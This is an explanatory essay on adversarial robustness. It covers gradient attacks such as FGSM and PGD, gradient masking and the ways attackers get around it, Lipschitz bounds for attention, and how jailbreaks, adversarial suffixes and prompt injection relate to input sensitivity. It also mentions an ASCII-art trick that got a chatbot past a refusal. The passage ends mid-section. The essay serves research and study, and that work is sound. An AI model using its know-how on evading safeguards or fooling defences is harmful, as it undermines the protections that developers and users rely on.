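# Adversarial attacks on language models: does sensitivity to small changes make them a structural problem?

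## What is an adversarial attack, and what would make the problem structural?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model fail. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return the name of the object in it. An attacker changes the pixel values of a panda photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network returns the name of something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

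Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also fail under attack, but the attacks can look different from those on image classifiers. Some are strings of apparent gibberish, and others are ordinary prose, such as a made-up role for the model to play. It is unclear whether a persuasive paragraph exploits the same weakness as a small change to an image's pixels. Researchers also disagree about where the weakness in image classifiers comes from, and people who call the problem "structural" can mean different things.

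### The formal definition

Write f for a classifier, x for an input (a list of n numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 and 1) and δ for the attacker's change. The changed input x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the true label of x + δ is still the true label of x.

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) also define a targeted version, in which the attacker needs one particular wrong answer instead of any wrong answer. The most important part of the definition is that the true label stays the same, so a person must still see a panda. No formula expresses that condition, so researchers keep ε small and assume the label doesn't change.

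The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a measure of size, and two norms are common in this literature. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders, so a budget means little unless the norm is given. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Moving every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms.

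*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies a small L∞ budget by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image file discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to give a different answer when every pixel changes by less than that. Experiments often allow more, such as 8/255.

An attacker can find a damaging δ by using the loss, the number that training lowers. A classifier's loss is high when the network assigns the true label a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel, and a small δ changes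 the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's entry times the change in that pixel. Under an L2 budget, the most damaging change points along the gradient. Under an L∞ budget, it moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry. Both rules are exact only where the loss is linear, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. A prompt-based attack is readable text that a person or another model writes without using gradients.

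### Worst-case and average sensitivity

A function's output can be steady under random changes to the input and still move a lot under a chosen one. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁ + 0.1x₂, and suppose an attacker can change the input by up to 0.1 in L2 norm. Changing x₁ by 0.1 moves the output by 1, while changing x₂ by the same amount moves it by 0.01. A change of that size in a random direction moves the output by about 0.64 on average, ignoring sign. If the label flips once the output has risen by 0.9, the attacker can flip it every time, while random noise of the same size flips it about one time in seven.

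Worst-case sensitivity is how far the output moves under the most damaging change within the budget, and average sensitivity is how far it moves under a random change of the same size. The gap between them is larger with many inputs than with two. For a linear function of n inputs, the typical (root-mean-square) effect of a random change is the worst-case effect divided by √n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the typical effect is 1/28 of the worst case. If the worst case is still 1 and the threshold still 0.9, random noise will in practice never flip the label.

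Real networks show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST, and these misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel raised the error to 100%. Random noise of the same size left the error between 2.2% and 2.6%. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the networks classified about half of them correctly.

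Training a network on random noise does little to protect it against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise as large as the changes the attack could make, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise. A comparable network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%. They argue that random noise, on average, doesn't shift an image in any direction that affects the network's output.

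Theorists therefore measure the two kinds of robustness separately. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines adversarial robustness as the average, over the data, of the smallest change that flips the predicted label, and defines a second quantity for uniform random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi (2016) proved bounds relating the two for nonlinear classifiers. If the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) does not curve too sharply, the classifier resists random noise even though a small, deliberately chosen change defeats it. Good performance on blurry or noisy inputs is thus very weak evidence of safety against an attacker.

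A function's Lipschitz constant limits how sensitive it can be at any input. It is the smallest number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, or the largest ratio of output change to input change. In the two-variable example L is almost exactly 10, so no change smaller than about 0.09 can raise the output by 0.9. For a network of many layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the constants of the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier of the time. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000.

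That figure is a large bound, which does not show that any adversarial example exists. The direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks, and the steepest part of the function may lie far from any real image. A small bound, however, would guarantee that no change within a given size produces an adversarial example.

### What counts as a small change to a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer turns the text into a sequence of token numbers. The model then replaces each number with the matching row of its embedding matrix, which holds one vector of d real numbers for each token, as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) describes. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, d is 4,096 and the vocabulary has more than 128,000 tokens. The model adds information about word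 order and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds to the vector at every position a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the whole computation as pseudocode. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

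After a language model looks up each token's vector in a table, the rest of its computation is continuous, much as in an image classifier, but its input is discrete. A pixel's value can move from 0.50 to 0.51, while a token can only be replaced by a different token, and the token with the next number in the vocabulary may be an unrelated word.

One workaround is to measure distance between embedding vectors and draw an ε-ball in embedding space. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no word, so a model can fail the test at points that no text can produce. Embeddings also tend to place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do. A ball wide enough to include a word's synonyms may therefore also include its opposite, which would change the true label within the ball.

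Counting edits has the same problem, because the number of edits doesn't track how much the meaning changes. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) sorts text attacks into changes of characters and changes of tokens, and notes that changing a single character can turn one word into another, so that an image generator draws a different object. Adding "not" to "the movie was good" is a one-word edit that reverses the meaning. "An enjoyable thriller" shares no words with the original but keeps the sentiment. The US standards institute NIST (2025) cites an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters. A chatbot refused the request when the word was typed normally but answered when it was drawn, although the two requests mean the same thing.

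The reason for having a budget is also weaker with chatbots. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which disputes whether research on attacks against language models is making any progress, traces the difference to what counts as a failure. The right label for an image depends on the image. If an attacker swaps a cat for a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct, so the attacker has to stay near the original picture. But a developer may want a model never to give instructions for building a weapon, whatever the input. An attacker may then send anything of any length, and counting only prompts within a fixed distance of some starting prompt would exclude attacks for no good reason.

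### What attackers know, and how researchers score them

An attacker with white-box access can read a model's weights and so compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box tests assume more access than most real attackers have, but NIST recognizes their value in testing a system against the worst case. Transfer, the tendency of an attack made on one model or input to work on another, makes the two kinds of access less distinct. Someone who cannot see inside a commercial model can develop an attack on a substitute model and then try it on the commercial one.

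Two kinds of attack matter most for language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides text in a web page, email or document that the model will process, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction from the user, who is usually the victim.

Image classifiers are scored by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a better attack may find failures that the tested one missed. For language models, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. This rate can vary widely depending on what counts as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating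 harmful requests without changing a word had a 100% success rate when answers were checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by hand.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that some studies count a single attempt per request and others count the best of many, so they estimate different quantities. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of fifty succeeds 92% of the time. The single-attempt rate resembles average sensitivity, and the best-of-fifty rate is closer to the worst case. A higher success rate in one study than in another, such as 65% against 40%, is weak evidence of a stronger attack unless both studies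 used the same requests, the same rules and a judge that works.

### Three meanings of "structural"

The strongest version of the structural claim is that the flaw is inherent, so any nonlinear network that performs its task well has adversarial examples, however it was trained. The claim has to exclude networks that perform badly, because one that gives every input the same label can never change its answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar claim about a common family of image networks, though "most" allows exceptions. A single network that is accurate and robust to attacks within a reasonable budget would refute the universal claim for that task.

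On a weaker reading, robust networks could exist, but ordinary training on ordinary data does not find them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue along these lines. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, including functions that stay constant around each training image. Standard training rewards correct answers on the training data but does not reward staying constant around it. If this is right, a different training objective or different data should reduce the vulnerability, and the practical dispute is about how much accuracy would be lost and how much data and computing power would be needed.

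A system's design can also produce the failure for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. Prompt injection is the clearest candidate. NIST defines it as an exploit of the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. A plainly worded command in an email is a large, readable change to the input, and a model that acts on it is doing what its training rewarded, but for the wrong author. Lowering the model's Lipschitz constant would not help the model distinguish who wrote which sentence. Attacks that succeed without finely tuned perturbations would support this explanation, as would defences that work by separating instructions from data without making the network less sensitive.

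An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker finds by search and appends to a request. The search can use gradients, as in an attack on an image classifier, but the goal is often a jailbreak, where no budget limits the change. This makes suffixes hard to classify in advance. If a suffix works because the network overreacts to a few odd tokens, it is the same kind of attack as the altered panda. It might instead work by steering the model towards agreeing, as a persuasive paragraph does, in which case it resembles image attacks mainly in the search method.

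## Does nonlinearity cause adversarial examples, or does linearity?

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by using an optimizer to search for the smallest change to each image that made the network return a chosen wrong label. The search kept succeeding, which was puzzling because the same networks classified new test images well. If a wrong answer lies so close to every image, test images should sometimes land on one. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples fill rare "pockets" of the input space, much as the rational numbers sit among the real numbers. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a real number picked at random is practically never rational. On this view, a deep network's many nonlinear layers produce a function irregular enough to have such pockets almost everywhere.

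One of the paper's own measurements fits this explanation poorly. Fooling a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, which scores each label by a weighted sum of the pixels, took changes averaging 0.062 per pixel. Fooling two networks with hidden layers of sigmoid units, which pass their input through an S-shaped curve, took 0.058 and 0.065. If nonlinear layers were the cause, the model without them should have been much harder to fool.

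Researchers have since argued both that networks are too nonlinear and that they are too linear. In their survey of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) still found no explanation that the field fully accepted.

### Why a linear score is easy to move

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the linear case. Suppose a model computes the score w·x, the sum of every input xᵢ times its weight wᵢ, and picks a label according to whether the score is above or below a threshold. A change η to the input moves the score by w·η. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the most damaging change is η = ε·sign(w), which moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

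ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effect grows in proportion to n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size m and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. If each input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 4,722m. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by εm√n, or about 12m. The ratio between the two is √n, or about 388. Unequal weights make the ratio somewhat smaller, about 310 for weights drawn from a bell curve.

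This explanation of the attack's advantage over random noise doesn't rely on pockets. But having many inputs doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile, because the score of an unaltered image can also grow with n. For example, a classifier could tell white pictures from black ones by adding up all the pixel values, each with weight m. A white picture scores 150,528m, a black one scores 0, and the threshold lies halfway. The attack still moves the score by 4,722m, but that is only about 6% of the distance to the threshold. A linear classifier is fragile when the attack's many small changes add up and the evidence in a real image mostly doesn't. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, the hiding of a message inside a picture, because the model responds to whatever matches its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

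### From the linear argument to an attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common neural networks, though nonlinear, are close to linear. A ReLU, the most widely used unit, passes positive inputs through unchanged and returns zero for negative ones. Engineers favour such units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. For the same reason, they tune sigmoid networks to stay on the steep, nearly linear middle of the curve.

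If a network is nearly linear around an image, the linear attack should work on it too. Write J(x) for the loss on image x with its true label. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x),

where ∇J(x) is the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the best change within the budget is

η = ε·sign(∇J(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one gradient computation per image, while the earlier search had to solve an optimization problem each time.

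Their main evidence is that the method works on real networks. With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST digits, FGSM raised a softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A person can still read digits altered by that much, because their pixels are almost all either black or white. A deeper network of maxout units, which return the largest of several linear functions, made fewer errors but assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% with ε = 0.1. For a logistic regression model, which is linear before its final step, FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly. The attack raised the error rate of one such model, which distinguished threes from sevens, from 1.6% to 99%.

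They also moved one image along the FGSM direction and tracked a network's scores. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. If the adversarial examples lay in a rare pocket, the wrong label would have appeared only briefly. Rare pockets also wouldn't explain why separately trained models make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misread an example made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which makes sense if both have learned roughly the same weights.

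The many-step form of the attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ))).

Here α is the size of one step, and Π reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε. If the loss were truly linear, PGD would do no better than FGSM, so the difference between the two is a rough test of how linear a network is.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a strongly nonlinear model, the radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near certain learned points. FGSM perturbations of the same size still gave an RBF network an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on unaltered images. However, every deep version they tried that was nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted its training data badly. They conclude that models that are easy to optimize are also easy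 to perturb.

The comparison with RBF models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) discusses support vector machines built on radial basis functions, which also resisted attack. These machines differ from neural networks in loss function and training procedure as well as nonlinearity, and any of those differences could explain their resistance.

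### How linear are trained networks?

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, ran both attacks on a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Such a network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, and PGD with twenty steps reduced it to 0.2%. The linear approximation is good enough to fool the network on more than half of all images, but most of the images it still classifies correctly after one step are misclassified under an attack that follows the curvature of the loss.

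A network of ReLU units is made of linear pieces. Within one piece, every unit stays either on or off, and the output is an exact linear function of the input. When a unit switches, the slope can change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every such switch along a straight line between two inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on the line from a test image to its FGSM version and on a line of the same length in a random direction. The line to the FGSM version crossed many pieces, so the networks were not strictly linear between the two images, and it usually crossed more pieces than the random line did. For normally trained networks on one of their two datasets, the median ratio of pieces crossed on the FGSM line to pieces crossed on the random line was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

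They take this to falsify the core assumption of the linear account, but the number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes, since a line can cross hundreds of pieces with nearly equal slopes. They acknowledge this, and they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path. These differed by more than 250% on average, so the slope at the starting point describes the rest of the path badly. That is much stronger evidence against near-linearity, but it doesn't contradict the success of FGSM, which needs only that the loss keep rising in the direction the attack takes. The gradient can change a great deal in all the other directions without affecting that.

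More surprisingly, both studies found that robust networks were more linear, whereas training against attacks should make networks less linear if too much linearity made them fragile. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in networks trained for robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an existing network a little longer on adversarial examples and found that the curvature of its loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves, fell sharply. The one-step and twenty-step attacks then did almost equal damage, leaving accuracies of 61.0% and 56.9%.

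They explain the link between curvature and robustness with a bound. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label flips, g the gradient at the image, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. If the loss near the image is well approximated by a quadratic function, the smallest L2 change that flips the label, r*, satisfies

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With no curvature, the right-hand side becomes c/‖g‖, the distance over which a loss with constant slope ‖g‖ rises by c. If c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the distance is 1 with no curvature, 0.5 with a curvature of 4, and 0.25 with a curvature of 24. Curvature shortens the distance because the loss gets steeper as the attacker moves.

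The gradient and the direction of greatest curvature roughly line up in practice. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 in a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. For two random directions in that space, it would be about 0.02.

A correlation between flatness and robustness could still be a side effect of training on attacks. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. The penalty grows with the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away, mainly in directions where curvature tends to be high. Against twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, a normally trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The curvature penalty raised this to 36.3%, and adversarial training raised it to 43.7%. A larger network reached 41.4% with the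 penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell in every case, from 94.9% to 81.2% for the ResNet-18 with the penalty.

This is good evidence that curvature is one cause, because deliberately changing it changed the robustness. It doesn't show that curvature is the only cause, since penalizing changes in the gradient may also affect the gradient's size.

These findings are consistent with the calculation for linear scores if we separate two properties that the phrase "too linear" combines. A function is straight if its slope stays the same, and steep if its slope is large. In the linear calculation, the damage comes from the sum of the absolute weights, which is a slope. Straightness only makes the worst direction easy to find. Suppose two images are a distance D apart and a model must score one +1 and the other −1. Any smooth function that does this has a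 slope of at least 2/D somewhere between them, and only a straight line never exceeds that slope, so bending the function can't lower its steepest slope on that path.

A linear model can be much steeper than its task requires if it puts large weights on directions in which the classes hardly differ. Nar and colleagues prove that this can happen in ordinary training. When all the training points lie in a low-dimensional flat slice of the input space, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss can place its boundary much closer to them than the best linear classifier would. Since both classifiers are linear, linearity alone can't explain why one is easier to attack. Steepness relative to the evidence in real images is the better explanation, and curvature makes the problem worse in nonlinear networks.

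### When nonlinearity hides the gradient

The linear account suggests defending a network by making it more nonlinear, so that its response to a growing perturbation levels off. But a levelled-off response can also mislead the people who test the network. For example, suppose a two-class network converts a score s into a probability p with a sigmoid and gives the first label when s is positive. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no signs, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p, which falls from 0.27 to about 10⁻⁴³ for an image with a score of 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD then have no direction to follow, so the network appears robust.

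Researchers call this gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons a defence seems to work until someone breaks it, and gives a saturated softmax as an example. The defence it examines had a different form of the problem, a loss surface full of spikes and local minima where a search that follows the gradient gets stuck. Much of this roughness came from random processing of the input, and switching the randomness off made the surface far smoother.

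The curvature bound shows another way a small gradient can be misleading. As the gradient shrinks to zero, the bound approaches √(2c/ν) instead of growing without limit. With c = 1 and a curvature ν of 200, the quadratic approximation puts an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1 from an image where the gradient is zero. Penalizing the gradient alone can therefore produce a network that looks flat at each training image but curves sharply nearby.

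Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured how common such errors were in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were said to resist attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on unusable gradients. Some contained steps with no derivative, some added randomness that made any single gradient unreliable, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

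Masking gradients gives little protection because an attacker can approximate them. If the network includes an operation with no derivative, the attacker runs it normally to get the output but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws.

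Athalye and colleagues also list ways to tell whether a network is masking its gradients. Many-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, and attackers who can read the weights should beat those who can't. Allowing larger changes to the input should make attacks more successful, up to 100% when there is no limit. Random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the gradient attack is probably failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.

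The RBF result needs the same caution because it comes from a one-step gradient attack on a model whose response weakens with distance from its learned points. Its true error rate under attack may be higher than 55.4%. The version of adversarial training that Athalye and colleagues examined did pass these tests, keeping 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Masking alone is therefore unlikely to explain the flattening that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed.

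### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians have proved a version of the linear account for networks that nobody has trained. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, consider a network with d inputs, a fixed number of layers and a single output whose sign serves as the label. Every weight is an independent draw from a bell curve. No layer may be too narrow: the narrowest must be at least as wide as some power of the logarithm of the widest, a weak condition that most designs would meet for large enough d. Then for any fixed nonzero input x, a step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − δ, and the step is small:

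(length of the step)/(length of x) ≤ C·√(log(1/δ)/d).

The constant C depends on the number of layers.

The reason is easiest to see in a random linear function, f(x) = w·x. When the number of dimensions d is large, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so w·x is only about 1/√d of its largest possible value, ‖w‖‖x‖. Moving x by |f(x)|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d, in the direction that shrinks |f(x)| fastest brings the output to zero, and moving slightly further flips its sign. With d = 150,528, that distance is about a quarter of one percent of the length of x.

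To extend this to a network, Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient hardly changes within a ball around x that is much larger than the step. The gradient jumps whenever a ReLU unit switches, but in a wide network each unit contributes little, and the jumps add up to a small fraction of the gradient. One step then works almost as it would on a linear function. Networks with many linear pieces can behave almost linearly, which is another reason not to rely on counting the pieces.

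Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove two of the restrictions. Their theorem sets no upper limit on layer width and covers a broad class of nonlinear units besides ReLUs. For two-layer networks, the unit's response must be continuous and not constant, and its slope must exist almost everywhere and grow no faster than some power of the input. As the number of inputs and the width both grow, the probability that one gradient step flips the output's sign approaches 1, while the step's length relative to the input approaches 0. They prove a similar result for networks with more layers.

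Montanari and Wu's proof also requires less linearity. Bartlett and colleagues needed the gradient to stay nearly constant in every direction around x, while Montanari and Wu need the function to be nearly straight only along the gradient. This is difficult to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function, so they fix the few combinations of weights that determine the gradient's direction and treat the remaining weights as a fresh random draw.

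Nonlinearity can prevent small changes from flipping the output of some random networks, but it does so by making the output almost constant. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows as fast as some power of the number of inputs, a random network can compute an almost constant function, so changes of any size rarely flip its output. Montanari and Wu give a similar example with units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If the inputs are too weak to reach the threshold, the network returns zero for all of them, so small changes have no effect.

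The theorems show that a network can be vulnerable before training begins, so vulnerability does not require bad data or a poor training objective. They establish much less about networks in use. A random network has learned no task, so its labels are neither right nor wrong. The proofs show that its output is unstable, which is not enough to meet the definition of an adversarial example. The stronger claim that every accurate nonlinear network is vulnerable concerns a different set of networks. Training also changes the property the proofs depend on, because it pushes the scores of real images away from zero and makes the weights depend on one another. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a network that starts from random weights stays nearly linear after training.

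## Are transformers unusually sensitive to their input?

The theorems about random networks don't directly apply to transformers, because attention multiplies parts of the input by one another. Research on transformers themselves seems to conflict. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, which suggests extreme sensitivity. Yet in experiments with strings of bits, transformers tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when a single bit changes. In language models, a tiny random change to the input can alter the generated text.

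### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Attention computes a weighted sum. It compares each position's vector with the vectors at other positions to produce scores, which softmax turns into weights. In the standard form, each score is a dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that this form has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

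The proof is short when each token is a single number. Write x₁, …, x_N for the tokens and a·xᵢ·xⱼ for the score between tokens i and j, where a is a learned number. If xᵢ = 0, all of token i's scores are 0, so all its weights are 1/N and its output is the mean of the tokens. At that point, the output changes with xᵢ at a rate of

a·Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N,

where Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out the tokens are. The variance can be as large as we like, so no single constant can limit the rate for every input.

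For example, if a = 1 and three tokens have values 0, 100 and −100, the output for the first token is 0. Raising that token to 0.01 changes its scores to about 0, 1 and −1, its weights to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its output to 57.5. If the other two tokens were 1 and −1, the same change would move the output by only 0.01.

The steepness comes from multiplying inputs together before the softmax, not from the softmax itself. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, half the value that some earlier work gave. When Kim and colleagues based the attention scores on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product, and made two of the learned matrices equal, attention had a finite constant for any given number of tokens.

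Ordinary transformers avoid the worst of this problem because a normalisation layer rescales every vector before attention receives it. The vectors' length therefore stays below some limit R, which depends only on the layer's learned parameters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens within this limit, the constant of a single attention unit of the kind that text-generating models use is at most

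√3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

A is the learned matrix that determines the scores, V is the learned matrix that transforms the vectors before attention adds them up, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For long inputs, the bound grows in proportion to √n, so it allows about ten times the sensitivity for a text 100 times as long.

This growth can occur when most positions attend to the same token. Changing that token then changes the output at most positions, so the total L2 change grows with the square root of the number of positions affected, even if the change at each one stays the same size. A larger constant for the whole sequence therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect on the next word, which the model predicts from the last position alone.

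Castin and colleagues also measured the constant near real inputs, using excerpts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In attention layers of BERT, an early language model, the constant grew roughly as the fourth root of n, so a text had to be 16 times as long to double it. The constant did grow as √n for vectors they constructed to be difficult, but they fed these directly to the attention layer, and there may be no text that produces them. In the trained version of GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer inputs also led to larger vectors after normalisation.

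### What an enforced bound costs

These results concern one attention layer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the constant of an entire transformer throughout training. After each training step, they reduced any weight matrix that could stretch a vector by more than a set amount. They also removed the normalisation layers. A transformer block normally adds its result to its input, so a block with a constant of 1 can double a change, and 24 such additions could multiply it by almost 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average instead, which avoids the doubling.

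Among 145-million-parameter models trained on internet text, one with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. The constant limits how much a model's output can change relative to a change in its input, where the size of a change is the largest root-mean-square change to any one token's vector. A constrained model matched the baseline only when the bound on its constant was raised to 10²⁶⁴, and it needed four times as much training text.

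Like the product bound for AlexNet, 10²⁶⁴ is an upper bound on the model's sensitivity, not a measurement of it. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next multiplies x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, but together they return the input unchanged. A stack of 264 of these alternating layers would have a product bound of 10²⁶⁴ and a true constant of 1.

There is also direct evidence that the bound is loose. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside the model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. If the outputs also stay within a few hundred units, they can change 10²⁶⁴ times as much as the inputs only when two inputs are less than 10⁻²⁶¹ apart, which is closer than the embeddings of any two different tokens.

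The 21.2% result also doesn't prove that an accurate language model has to be very sensitive. Newhouse and colleagues kept the constant below 10 by restricting every weight matrix separately, which rules out many functions whose true constant is below 10. On a much smaller dataset of Shakespeare, a model with a constant below 2 did better than a standard baseline, although they warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

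Small bounds are more informative, and certified defences rely on them. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that labelled about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. One had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The accuracy of the classifier with the smaller bound fell more slowly as the attacker's L2 budget grew. They didn't run the same test on their language models.

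### Sensitivity to a single bit

Other researchers replace text with strings of bits, for which the smallest possible change is flipping one bit. A Boolean function f takes n bits and returns one. Its sensitivity at an input x is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of bits i for which flipping bit i changes f(x)).

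Dividing by n gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

The parity function returns 1 if the number of ones is even and 0 if it is odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so on three bits the sensitivity is 3 at all eight inputs and the average is 3. The majority function returns whichever bit is more common. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes the majority, so the sensitivity is 0. At each of the other six inputs, such as 110, flipping either of the two matching bits changes the majority, so the sensitivity is 2. The average is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

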